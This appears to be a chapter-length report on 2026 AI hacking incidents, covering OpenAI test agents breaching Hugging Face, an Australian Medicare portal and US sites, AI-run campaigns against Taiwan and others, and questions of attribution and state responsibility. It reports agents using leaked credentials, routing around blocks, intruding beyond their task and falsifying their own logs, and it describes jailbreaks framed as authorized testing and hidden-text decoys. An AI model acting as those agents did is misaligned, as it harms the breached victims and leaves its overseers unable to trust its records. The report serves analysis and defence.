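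### Other incidents in laboratory tests

The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious of several incidents. OpenAI's agents also used four accounts on four outside services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular as separate.

| Incident | Date | Who noticed | What the victim first believed | When the public learned whose agents they were |
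|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use leaked credentials of Hugging Face users, and create a small web program there | May 13 and 26 | Unknown | Unknown | August 26 |
| Agents take over OpenAI's own package server | June 26 to July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring | A test run was misusing the server | August 5 |
| Agents use a Modal customer's program as a base | July 9 to 13 | Hugging Face, while tracing its intruder | Unknown | July 28 |
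| Agents store files in an account at Organization 1 | July 9 to 13 | Hugging Face and OpenAI, in their investigations | Unknown | July 28, without the company's name |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face | People had launched the agent | July 21 |
| Incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Incidents involving Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

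Hugging Face is the only outside victim in the table known to have noticed that it was breached. The agents entered some of the other accounts with previously leaked credentials, so their activity may have looked like ordinary logins. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the affected services, which suggests that at least some of them had not known. Victims that never notice an intrusion won't blame the wrong government for it, but they also won't ask a developer to check its records.

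### If the model had been Chinese

Schneier asked his readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had carried out the same intrusion. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. He did not argue the point further. If Covino and colleagues are right that the Hugging Face case is the first of its kind, there is no earlier Chinese case to compare it with, but other evidence bears on his claim.

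The server name supports his view. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an American company's server, and nobody seems to have taken this as a sign that the US government was behind the attack. If the name had come from a Chinese laboratory, many people would probably have suspected the Chinese government, as a congressman did over the flaws in DeepSeek's code.

The timing would have increased suspicion. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its powerful Kimi K3 model on the day Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and The Stack reported that the model "rocked global markets". Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. In June, the administration had used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models over a weakness in their hacking safeguards. Officials this worried about Chinese competition and AI hacking might not have waited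 five days for an innocent explanation.

The intrusions of 2025 are evidence against his view. Anthropic's accusation led to headlines such as Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, but no visible international crisis followed. An accident that hit one American company should provoke a milder response than deliberate spying, at least if the US government believed it was an accident.

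OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence on the day that OpenAI found the credentials, and Hugging Face accepted the explanation. A Chinese company in OpenAI's position would have had more reason to hesitate, because contacting the victim could expose it to American sanctions or prosecution. If it did come forward, American officials might not have believed it, because they would have had to consider whether it was covering for its government. A longer delay would also have left more time for a real dispute between the United States and China to make an attack seem plausible.

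Schneier's hypothetical also makes the attacker Chinese and thereby turns a domestic accident into a foreign intrusion. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model broke into an American company, which turned to a Chinese model for help. Testing whether China would have been treated more harshly requires imagining OpenAI's agents breaking into a Chinese company such as Z.ai. Chinese officials would then have had similar reasons to doubt that the attack was a test gone wrong, especially since OpenAI had told its models to hack and had removed the filters that would have stopped them.

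## August to November 2026: telling an agent under orders from one acting on its own

OpenAI could work out what its agents did at Hugging Face because it had their instructions and a record of their reasoning. The investigators of three other AI-run campaigns in 2026 had no such access. They learned that people were behind the attacks mainly because the attackers' files had ended up on the open internet. Without those files, an outsider would have seen only what the agents did to the networks they attacked, and an agent acting on its own can do the same things as one under orders.

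### Three campaigns and how far each attribution went

On August 12, the Israeli AI company Dream described a four-day intrusion into an Asian government's systems in early July. Dream did not name the victim, but a person with knowledge of the incident told the Financial Times that it was Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*. Up to eight AI agents worked at once. They mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 user accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The operation then spread to a nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies and some of the government's suppliers.

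Dream had found an online archive of 1,395 files from the operation. The operators' internal communications were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Dream saw a "high probability" that they were connected to China, but it did not attribute the campaign to any country or hacking group.

The stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, but Taiwan uses that script, so Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck pointed out that it describes the victim and is no evidence about the attacker. In his comment, reposted by Halligan in *China hacks Taiwan with autonomous AI*, he still thought the evidence supported an operator who wrote mainland Chinese and chose targets that would interest Beijing. Some coverage went well beyond that by naming China as the attacker. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied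 to Chinese hackers* begins "China launched".

The next day, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said it had found "clear indications" that attacks on government agencies came from overseas and combined conventional hacking with AI agents, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). This seemed to confirm the case, but Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI cinesi attaccano agenzie governative di Taiwan* reports that the ministry dated the start of the attacks to July 20, more than two weeks after the intrusion in Dream's archive. The ministry may have been describing a later stage of the campaign or a different campaign.

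The second campaign was smaller. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced it to a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai, in southern China. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* dates the findings to July 30. The operator used the messaging app Telegram to send commands to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. In the one session Unit 42 recovered, from May 7, the agent looked for vulnerable software, tried to break in, gave up and researched a more promising target. The researchers found the initial task but no later instruction from the operator.

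None of the agent's own attempts succeeded. Working by hand, the operator stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

Unit 42 identified the operator largely from the person's public programming projects. It called the operator an opportunist and a self-described security researcher, and gave no level of confidence. It named no sponsor but did not rule one out, and the operator's several days of attacks on a government body in Malaysia make one more plausible. On the other hand, the agent had attacked systems inside China indiscriminately, which someone working for Beijing would have had good reason to prevent.

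Google disclosed the third campaign on November 16. Its analysts had found an exposed server running a system they called exploit_agent, which studies security fixes for popular web software, works out what flaw each fix closes, and attacks sites that have not installed it. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the analysts attributed the campaign to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but named no group or state. Victims' data on the server appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not establish that an exploit written by the system was used to steal the data, so some of it may have come from more ordinary break-ins.

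| | Taiwan | Zhuhai | French websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Dream | Unit 42 | Google |
| Main evidence about the operator | Internal communications in Simplified Chinese | Exposed workspace and public programming projects | Comments in Russian |
| Attribution | Probably connected to China | A person in Zhuhai | Russian speakers |
| Confidence claimed | "High probability" | No level given | No level reported |
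| Government accused | None | None | None |

Only Unit 42 traced the activity to an individual, partly because the agent made a mistake. The operator had been fairly careful, emptying folders after use and turning off local storage for some conversations. But in response to a Telegram command, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory, which exposed the whole workspace. Operators whose agents don't make such mistakes are probably missing from the public record.

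### What agents do to the traditional evidence

The Taiwan and Zhuhai campaigns both used Hermes, a framework that lets a language model carry out long tasks with tools. Both operators wrote Chinese, and the campaigns took place within about two months of each other. Their shared use of Hermes doesn't establish a connection, because anyone can download it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups have been experimenting with the same kinds of free frameworks, which their makers intended for security testing. On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had used one of them, ARTEX, against banks, governments, hospitals and other targets since at least August. The use of AI alone narrows the list of suspects even less. A Google researcher quoted by Cybersecurity Dive thought it safe to assume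 that all attackers now use it in some way.

The parts that operators add are better evidence. The framework in the Taiwan case had research sessions called "Learning Cycles", and the Zhuhai operator had written custom procedures for the agent. If either turned up in another intrusion, it could link that intrusion to the earlier one. Google also found a China-linked group building its own attack framework. Code that only one group has would be as useful to investigators as rare malware has been.

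**Working hours.** An agent can work all night, so its activity doesn't reveal its operator's time zone. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to China in 2025, the operators still kept office hours because their framework stopped for their approval. In the session from Zhuhai, the only known human input is the first task, and one timestamp reveals almost nothing about a person's routine. Exploit_agent starts when a software company publishes a fix, so its busy periods would follow those companies' release schedules and might match the working hours of engineers who had nothing to do with the attack.

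One of the Russian comments that Google found was an instruction to enter access keys in the configuration file, not in a chat. A model may have written it, because it sounds like advice from a chatbot helping the operator set up the system. Chatbots usually answer in the language of the question, so the comment would still suggest that someone wrote to the model in Russian. But an operator can ask for comments in any language, and a model will write them without the awkward phrases that might give away a human forger. Messages that people write to an agent are better evidence than the agent's output, because they are more likely to contain the writers' own slang and mistakes.

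**Habits of work.** An agent's methods may not identify its operator. Two unrelated operators who use the same model and framework may work in much the same way, while one who changes models may look like two. The Zhuhai operator had set up access to models from seven companies. In a report on detecting hostile agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect agents to vary their methods so much that any recognizable pattern will soon be out of date. That may not happen soon, since Google found that current frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces in network traffic and code. Investigators can use those traces to detect an agent and perhaps identify its framework, but not to determine who started it.

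**Choice of targets.** The Zhuhai agent chose its targets for reasons that had little to do with any particular victim. It dropped its first choice of software after finding only 84 installations, compared ten product families, and settled on one with about 647,000 installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. It then sampled about 100 of the Chinese systems and examined roughly 40. Investigators normally ask who would want to attack a given victim, but looking for a common enemy of those 40 could mislead them, because the agent had drawn the sample to save effort.

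The attack on the Malaysian government body is more informative, because the operator carried it out by hand, returned over several days and hid the source of later attempts. In the Taiwan case, the spread to the nuclear agency and the energy companies would suggest an intelligence service if a person chose those targets, but it would be much weaker evidence of one if the agents found them by following connections from the first victims.

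Using agents weakens secret intelligence less than it weakens other kinds of evidence. Human hackers who share an office may never write their orders down, but an agent's orders have to be recorded in some form. An intelligence service that intercepted the Zhuhai operator's Telegram messages would have had the orders word for word. However, there may be fewer messages to intercept, because one order can start many hours of work.

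### Evidence that agents leave behind

The best new evidence is a recovered prompt, the text in which a person told the agent what to do. It can settle whether the agent had orders to attack, which evidence about servers cannot. Investigators usually get prompts only if the operator or the agent exposes them. A prompt can also lead investigators only to the person who typed it, not to any state that person was working for.

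Agent logs record the steps an agent took and often the model's reasoning about them. Unit 42 learned from them that DeepSeek had picked the second target itself. In another case, Trend Micro used leaked conversations between operators and their agent to reconstruct break-ins at six Mexican government bodies between December 27, 2025, and January 4, 2026. The company used indicators of compromise from someone else's report on the same attacks to confirm that both had been watching the same group.

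Logs can be unreliable too. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records, and a model's stated reason for a step may not be the real one. An archive like the one Dream found would also be tempting to forge, since a model can write hundreds of plausible files in a day. Investigators can check such an archive against the victim's login records. To match them, a forger would have to know which accounts the intruder entered and when, which usually only the intruder and the victim know.

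An operator can't erase a model provider's records by changing settings on a personal computer. The Zhuhai operator sent requests for Western models through an intermediary to make them harder to trace, but OpenAI still disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 had shared its findings. The operator reached DeepSeek directly, so DeepSeek probably has the fullest record of the campaign, if it kept its logs. An investigator outside China would need cooperation from DeepSeek or Beijing to see them.

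The account may still belong to a theft victim, as in some of the cases Anthropic described. According to Help Net Security, thieves now resell access to AI models through underground shops that Google calls "LLM Mixers". In one case, a network of hijacked machines used leaked credentials to make millions of requests in about 24 hours. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers are spreading requests across several models and companies so that no provider sees enough to recognize an attack. They propose an exchange where providers and hosting companies would pool what they see.

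Invented results are a weaker clue. An agent that invents a password will try to use it, so repeated failures of this kind in the victim's logs may suggest that a model was at work. Otto reports that within days of two security fixes on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, most of them useless and probably AI-generated. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think such inventions are rapidly disappearing. They cite the software project curl, where more bug reports now describe real flaws than before people used AI to write them. Both observations can be right, because people have more reason to check a bug before reporting it to curl's developers than to check an exploit before posting it online. Human hackers also make failed attempts, and even if the failures came from a model, they wouldn't show who gave the orders.

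#### Decoys for AI visitors

A honeypot is a decoy system that no legitimate user has reason to enter. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend building honeypots to attract AI agents and record how they behave.

Defenders could detect an AI visitor by putting something in a decoy that only a language model is likely to act on, such as a hidden line of text asking the reader to open a certain file. An ordinary script would not act on the text, and a person would probably miss it or suspect a trap, so a visitor that opens the file within seconds is probably a model. Defenders could also use the decoy to ask the visitor to state its task. The answer would be the closest thing to the agent's prompt that a victim could get without the attacker's files, although the agent might refuse, lie or repeat a cover story.

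If the agent runs on a company's service, the log search that Chocron and colleagues proposed could also trace the hidden text to an account.

Decoys work just as well on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because decoys depend on the agent's behavior and not on anyone's records. An operator can counter them by telling the agent to ignore such requests, or by training an open-weight model to ignore them, but it is unclear how often this would work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that almost nothing is known about how hostile agents behave, and they ask organizations that already run honeypots to start collecting data on agents.

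#### Identifiers for agents

The same report proposes that agents carry identifiers when they deal with critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Each identifier would be a lasting cryptographic credential, attached to the agent's traffic, that others could verify but not easily forge. A water company could then record which agents had visited and ask the credential's issuer about any that caused trouble.

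Someone who sends an agent to break into a water plant will leave the identifier off or steal another agent's. The scheme could still help indirectly, because if most legitimate agents carried identifiers, an agent without one would attract attention.

Identifiers might be more useful for accidents, since a developer that did not mean to attack anyone has no motive to hide. But they probably would not have solved the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's agents had no permission to be on the internet and attacked from another company's service. An identifier that OpenAI attached to approved traffic would not have appeared on the attack traffic.

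Mittelsteadt and colleagues hope that identity systems will also help establish what an agent intends. A credential could state the purpose for which the operator registered the agent, but it could not show that the operator was honest or that the agent kept to that purpose.

| Evidence | Identifies the model? | Identifies the operator? | Shows the instruction? | With an open-weight model on the attacker's own machines |
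|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered prompts | Sometimes | Sometimes, through language and details | Yes, if complete | Useful if someone obtains the attacker's files |
| Agent logs | Often, though not in the Taiwan case | Sometimes | Partly | Useful if someone obtains the attacker's files |
| Provider records | Yes | Only an account, perhaps a stolen one | Yes | No provider has records |
| Invented results | No | No | No | Still a weak sign of AI |
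| Decoys | Perhaps | Rarely, unless a provider can match the planted text | Perhaps, if the agent reveals it | Still work, unless the operator trains the model to ignore them |
| Agent identifiers | Perhaps | Yes, if genuine | No | The operator can leave them off |

When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, the attacker holds any evidence beyond the agents' behavior. In the Taiwan case, which comes close to this, the archive showed how the agents divided their work and what they stole, but Dream's researchers could not determine which model drove the agents.

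### The same behavior under different instructions

Taiwan's own network records alone would give investigators good evidence that the intruder could reason and adapt, but would not show whether it was acting under orders. Hogue-Spears wrote that the intrusion looks like a security scan in ordinary logs. The sequence of actions gave it away. An account that the agents had taken over moved on to systems it had never used before and tried the same suspected weakness until it worked. A spy's agent, a hired tester's agent and an agent that had escaped from a laboratory's hacking test would all leave that sequence.

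The difference between misuse and unsanctioned action is what people asked the AI to do, which a network doesn't record. Published reports often reveal little too, as *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) roughly shows. The website, which compiles these reports and warns that it will have gotten some wrong, had listed 289 attacks since 2023 in which AI use was stated or suspected, as of November 17. In 170 of them, nobody had named the model. It classed 25 as attacks that the AI "ran on its own", but this category measures how much of the attack the AI carried out, so it can include agents that someone ordered to attack.

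Even a complete prompt may not show whether a hacking task was an attack or a test. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the attackers got around the model's safeguards by falsely presenting the work as authorized security testing. OpenAI had given its agents a hacking task that really was a test, so the two prompts could read almost alike. To tell them apart, an investigator has to look outside the prompt for a client who agreed to the testing or a laboratory that was running it.

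Orders can also be vague. If an operator tells an agent to find something worth attacking and it breaks into a hospital's systems, the operator may truthfully claim never to have mentioned a hospital. This is still misuse, because the operator ordered an attack and left the agent to choose the victim. If the operator had instead named one company and the agent had gone on to attack another, the second break-in would be unsanctioned. Without the prompt, the hospital could not tell whether the agent had followed a vague order or gone beyond a specific one.

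The problem may be easier than this suggests, because the choice of targets and the use of stolen data still reveal a purpose. The Taiwan intruders took personnel records and, according to SecurityBrief Asia, set up lasting access to a government web application. Both would be valuable to a spy agency, and an AI agent only trying to finish a test would seldom need to come back. The Zhuhai operator searched stolen data for the codes that keep users logged in, presumably to take over their sessions. The server that Google found had a script for removing other hackers' means of access, which suggests that someone wanted exclusive access to the victims' systems.

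The objection is strongest when someone uses the data. If the personnel records went on sale, or foreign intelligence agents approached the people in them, a person would clearly be benefiting from the theft. An AI agent acting on its own might leave stolen files where a criminal could find them, but that is less likely, and investigators could look for signs of it.

But this evidence often comes late. A spy agency may keep personnel records for years before using them, or use them without anyone noticing, while a government may have to respond within days. Investigators can identify the targets sooner, but targets are easier to misread. For example, a criminal who wanted to build a better hacking agent would have taken the same test-related files that OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face.

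## September to December 2026: governments as victims and the search for rules

In September 2026, OpenAI told several governments that its agents had been probing their websites months earlier. Officials who find a foreign intruder on a government system usually suspect another state. In the best-documented case, Australian officials had little chance to do so because they learned of the intruder from OpenAI.

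### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, OpenAI was running an internal test in which agents answered questions by searching the internet. One agent, which ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had to research public spending on medicine in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in Canberra (still June 18 in California), it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance program, and obtained both public and non-public data.

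OpenAI found this out on August 11, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company had begun reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI then took another month to notify anyone, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts".

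At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, Canberra time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to a public inbox meant for tips about security flaws, and staff did not see it until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. According to the government's chronology, relayed in Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*, the agency and OpenAI had their first technical conversation on September 22. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later.

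Nobody in the Australian government appears to have noticed the agent before the email came. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why government systems had missed it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if his company had kept quiet, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

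There is also no sign that anyone suspected a foreign state. The email identified both the intrusion and the intruder, so the government never had an unexplained break-in to attribute. The chronology's entries through September 15 describe staff checking whether the flaw was real and mention no other suspect. That is weak evidence about what officials thought privately, but they had little reason to look for another culprit.

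The incident might have been attributed differently if Services Australia had spotted the agent in June. Its staff would have seen an unknown visitor try one health agency, move on to another, read internal settings and leave a small file on the server. A spy checking whether a server would accept malicious software could do the same.

### Whether it was a hack

Albanese said the portal had repeatedly rejected the agent's requests, but the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, told reporters that the agent had chosen to "scale the fence", though he called the impact relatively minor.

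A day later, some experts doubted that the portal had had an access barrier for the agent to bypass. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) described a review by Recorded Future News of archived copies of the website's code. The portal had needed no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also let any visitor in as a guest, and the site's code sent people who wanted statistics to the guest entrance. This public code may also have contained the internal file names that the agent allegedly uncovered. The files the agent wrote to the server may have been charts, which the portal saved whenever a visitor asked for one.

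Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". He could not understand why "an AI agent reading a website" was getting so much attention in the same week as a serious breach at the FBI.

OpenAI's email, which ABC News later obtained, suggests that the agent did more than read a website. The company's security team wrote that the model had found a way to "make the server carry out instructions" sent through the public interface. The model had used this to read parts of internal program files and create "a small test file", which it then read back. This description does not fit an automatically saved chart.

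The two accounts agree that the agent needed no password but differ over what it did after it got in. The email is better evidence on that point, because OpenAI had the agent's records and nothing to gain by making its behavior sound worse. Services Australia's testers also confirmed that the flaw existed. Albanese's phrase "unauthorized access" therefore seems fair, as does Kwon's remark that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". As of September 25, neither side had released the agent's activity logs, which would settle most of the remaining questions.

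In Illinois in 2011, investigators named a Russian IP address before establishing that anyone had broken in. Australia risked a milder version of that mistake. Albanese accused a company that had already confessed, but a foreign government could have pointed to the guest entrance and denied that there was any break-in to attribute.

At first, the government probably understated what the agents had done on the other websites. Information Age reported that Marles called their contact with the Institute of Health and Welfare and two state agencies "entirely normal". But researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI behavior, found that when an agent was blocked from downloading a public file from the institute's main site, it fetched the file from a server used for testing. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian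 government websites, including some non-public data.

### The American and Canadian websites

In August, experts warned about US government systems in Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026). Agents had already been testing those systems' limits since at least June. Most of the public evidence comes from *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which searched the records of two public services that agents had used to fetch web pages.

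On June 17, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website with data on civil rights in schools. The requests included one crude, failed attempt to get past the site's filters. They matched a question in a web research test that Google had published. The question was which of four southern states had the most school counselors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment.

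An investigator at the department would have had trouble guessing that the requests were apparently meant to answer a quiz question. They went through a Portuguese web archive, so the department's logs would probably have shown traffic from Portugal. The subject was racial harassment in American schools, and congressional elections were less than five months away, so the investigator could easily have suspected a foreign influence campaign.

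Several clues suggest that this traffic came from OpenAI. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Anyone could have added that tag, and any laboratory could have used Google's test, so each clue is weak evidence on its own. But nearly all the tagged requests were attempts to answer that one question, and the method resembled earlier activity that the same researchers had traced to OpenAI. The company said it was still investigating.

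Cable and colleagues were more cautious about Canada. On May 28 and June 9, someone used the Portuguese archive to send 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests were hacking attempts, and all thirteen seem to have failed. The tactics and timing resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers declined to confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

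Other agents used aggressive methods short of hacking on websites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five US states. One used login details it found online to reach Census Bureau data that was already public, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Others reposted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on another website.

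There is no public record of how American officials first interpreted this traffic. Their statements came after OpenAI and the researchers had told them about it, and concerned the damage. The Commission said it knew of no unauthorized access to non-public information, the Commerce Department said the census data was public, and the Education Department said it had found no effect on its systems. These statements do not indicate whether anyone had noticed the agents in June or, if so, whom they suspected.

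Outsiders disagreed about how serious it was. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* quotes Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, who called it "another example of a loss of human control" in an interview. Mint's *OpenAI agents hacked US government websites* concludes, despite its headline, that the misbehavior seems to have been "aggressive web browsing". That conclusion fits the evidence better than the headline does, except at the Education Department, where one agent did try to hack the site.

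### When an agent's act counts as a state's

Australia's intruder came from an American company. Whether that makes the United States responsible depends on international law. The usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility, finished in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as a statement of existing law. Under Article 2, a state is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

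| Who runs the agent | Does its act count as the state's? | Article |
|---|---|---|
| A government body, such as a ministry or an army unit | Yes | 4 |
| A company exercising government powers that the law gives it | Yes, while it uses those powers | 5 |
| A government body whose agent goes beyond its orders | Probably yes | 7 |
| A private company acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Yes, for what the state instructed or controlled | 8 |
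| A private company testing its own model | No | None applies |
| Anyone, if the state later acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own | Yes, to the extent that it does so | 11 |

The Commission had people and institutions in mind, and an AI agent is neither. The simplest solution is to treat the agent as a tool, so that its acts count as those of whoever runs it. On that view the Medicare breach was OpenAI's act. It was not an act of the United States, because there is no evidence that any American official instructed the company to do it or controlled the test. OpenAI's nationality does not change this, and neither would an ordinary contract to supply the government with software.

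Article 4 applies to a state laboratory if the laboratory is part of the government. An army research unit is, but a state-owned company is not necessarily, since the Commission did not consider ownership enough by itself. The boundary is also unclear in the United States, where private contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories.

If an army unit's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign network, the government can't avoid responsibility just by proving that nobody ordered the break-in. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the acts of officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they were acting in their official capacity. This rule covers AI agents only by analogy, but the opposite rule would reward governments for supervising their agents badly. The government could instead plead force majeure, an unforeseen event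 beyond its control that made it impossible to meet its obligations. That defense fails if the government's own conduct helped cause the event or if it had accepted the risk, and a government that tests hacking agents behind weak barriers has probably done both.

The "rogue AI" excuse is weaker in law than in politics, at least for a government's own laboratories. It works better when the government hires an outside contractor.

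Suppose an intelligence service pays a private contractor to break into one foreign company, and the contractor's agent decides to attack a hospital as well. Under Article 8, the break-in at the company is attributable to the state. Whether the hospital attack is too depends on a distinction in the Commission's commentary between acts that were incidental to the mission and acts that clearly went beyond it. If the agent attacked the hospital because its network led to the company's, the state is probably responsible for that attack too. If the hospital had nothing to do with the mission, the state probably isn't responsible, unless it controlled the operation closely enough to be responsible even for acts that violated its instructions.

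The test for control is strict. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and helped to select their targets, but did not attribute the rebels' abuses to it because the Court lacked proof of "effective control" over the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999, an international criminal tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organized armed groups, but the Court kept its stricter test in 2007.

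Neither test fits an AI agent well. The people running an agent may be able to stop it at any moment, which looks like complete control, but not know what it will do next. A court would have to decide which of these facts matters, and none seems to have done so.

A state can become responsible for conduct by adopting it after the fact. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice attributed the continuing occupation to Iran, though not the original attack, because the country's leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to keep the hostages. A government could similarly adopt an AI agent's conduct by announcing that it approved of a break-in and would keep the access. Praise alone would not be enough. Quietly using the stolen data is harder to classify, because Article 11 requires a state to acknowledge the conduct as its own,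 and intelligence agencies rarely acknowledge their operations.

Even an act that can be attributed to a state may not violate international law. There is no general ban on spying, and governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer without causing damage violates a country's sovereignty. If an American agency had run the agent that read Australia's aggregate health statistics, Australia would have had strong grounds for a diplomatic complaint, but it is doubtful that it would have had a legal claim.

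### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

A state can also be responsible for failing to act, and it may then be unnecessary to prove who caused the harm. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court held that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of other states.

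States disagree about whether this duty applies to computer networks. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that it does. The United States and Britain have said there isn't enough state practice to establish a binding rule, and in 2015 United Nations experts listed the idea only as a voluntary norm. Australia's published view is that a state should take reasonable steps to end a wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows of the act and is able to end it.

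The duty would have done little for Australia in June, even if everyone had accepted it. The US government did not know about the agent, and OpenAI didn't find out until August, long after the access had ended. Some lawyers would also ask what a government should have known. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts accepted that test, but that most also rejected a general duty to take preventive measures.

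The duty is more useful while the agent is still active. If a victim's government can show that an intrusion is coming from a laboratory in another country, it does not need to prove who gave the order before demanding that the other government stop the intrusion. If that government shuts the agent down within hours, this is some evidence of an accident, though a guilty government might do the same after getting what it wanted.

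### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On September 25, the day after Albanese's announcement, the United States announced after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports the American account, in which both sides had agreed on that name. Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. China's statement of September 26 calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

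The definition of an incident matters more than the channel's name. A channel that covered only AI in weapons would not help when an agent accessed a ministry's statistics without being told to. A channel that each side used only after serious damage would come too late, because officials form their suspicions before then.

In RAND's exercises, participants wanted such a back channel to exist before a crisis. But the Medicare case shows how a working channel could make things worse. Suppose OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese ministry's portal on June 18, and Chinese officials had noticed within a week and asked Washington about it. American officials would have checked with their own agencies and truthfully answered that they knew of no such operation. In August, OpenAI would have discovered that its agent was responsible. By the time Washington passed this on, Beijing would have had the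 American denial for weeks, and the correction would have made it look like a lie that Washington could no longer maintain.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to report accidents with their own nuclear weapons, and each government knew where its weapons were. A government making a similar promise about AI agents would depend on private companies to know what happened and report it.

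### Where the time went

OpenAI's notice took 84 days to reach Services Australia and another nine to reach the prime minister's office. The delays had different causes, and a reporting duty would shorten only some of them.

| Stage | Days | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's access to OpenAI's discovery | 54 | Monitoring agents while they run |
| From discovery to the email | 30 | A legal deadline for reporting |
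| From the email to the Australian Signals Directorate | 5 | A designated contact instead of a public inbox |
| From there to the prime minister's office | about 4 | Rules for passing reports upward |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security, who thought the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government had taken to detect the incident. A duty to report does not shorten that delay unless it includes a duty to look for incidents.

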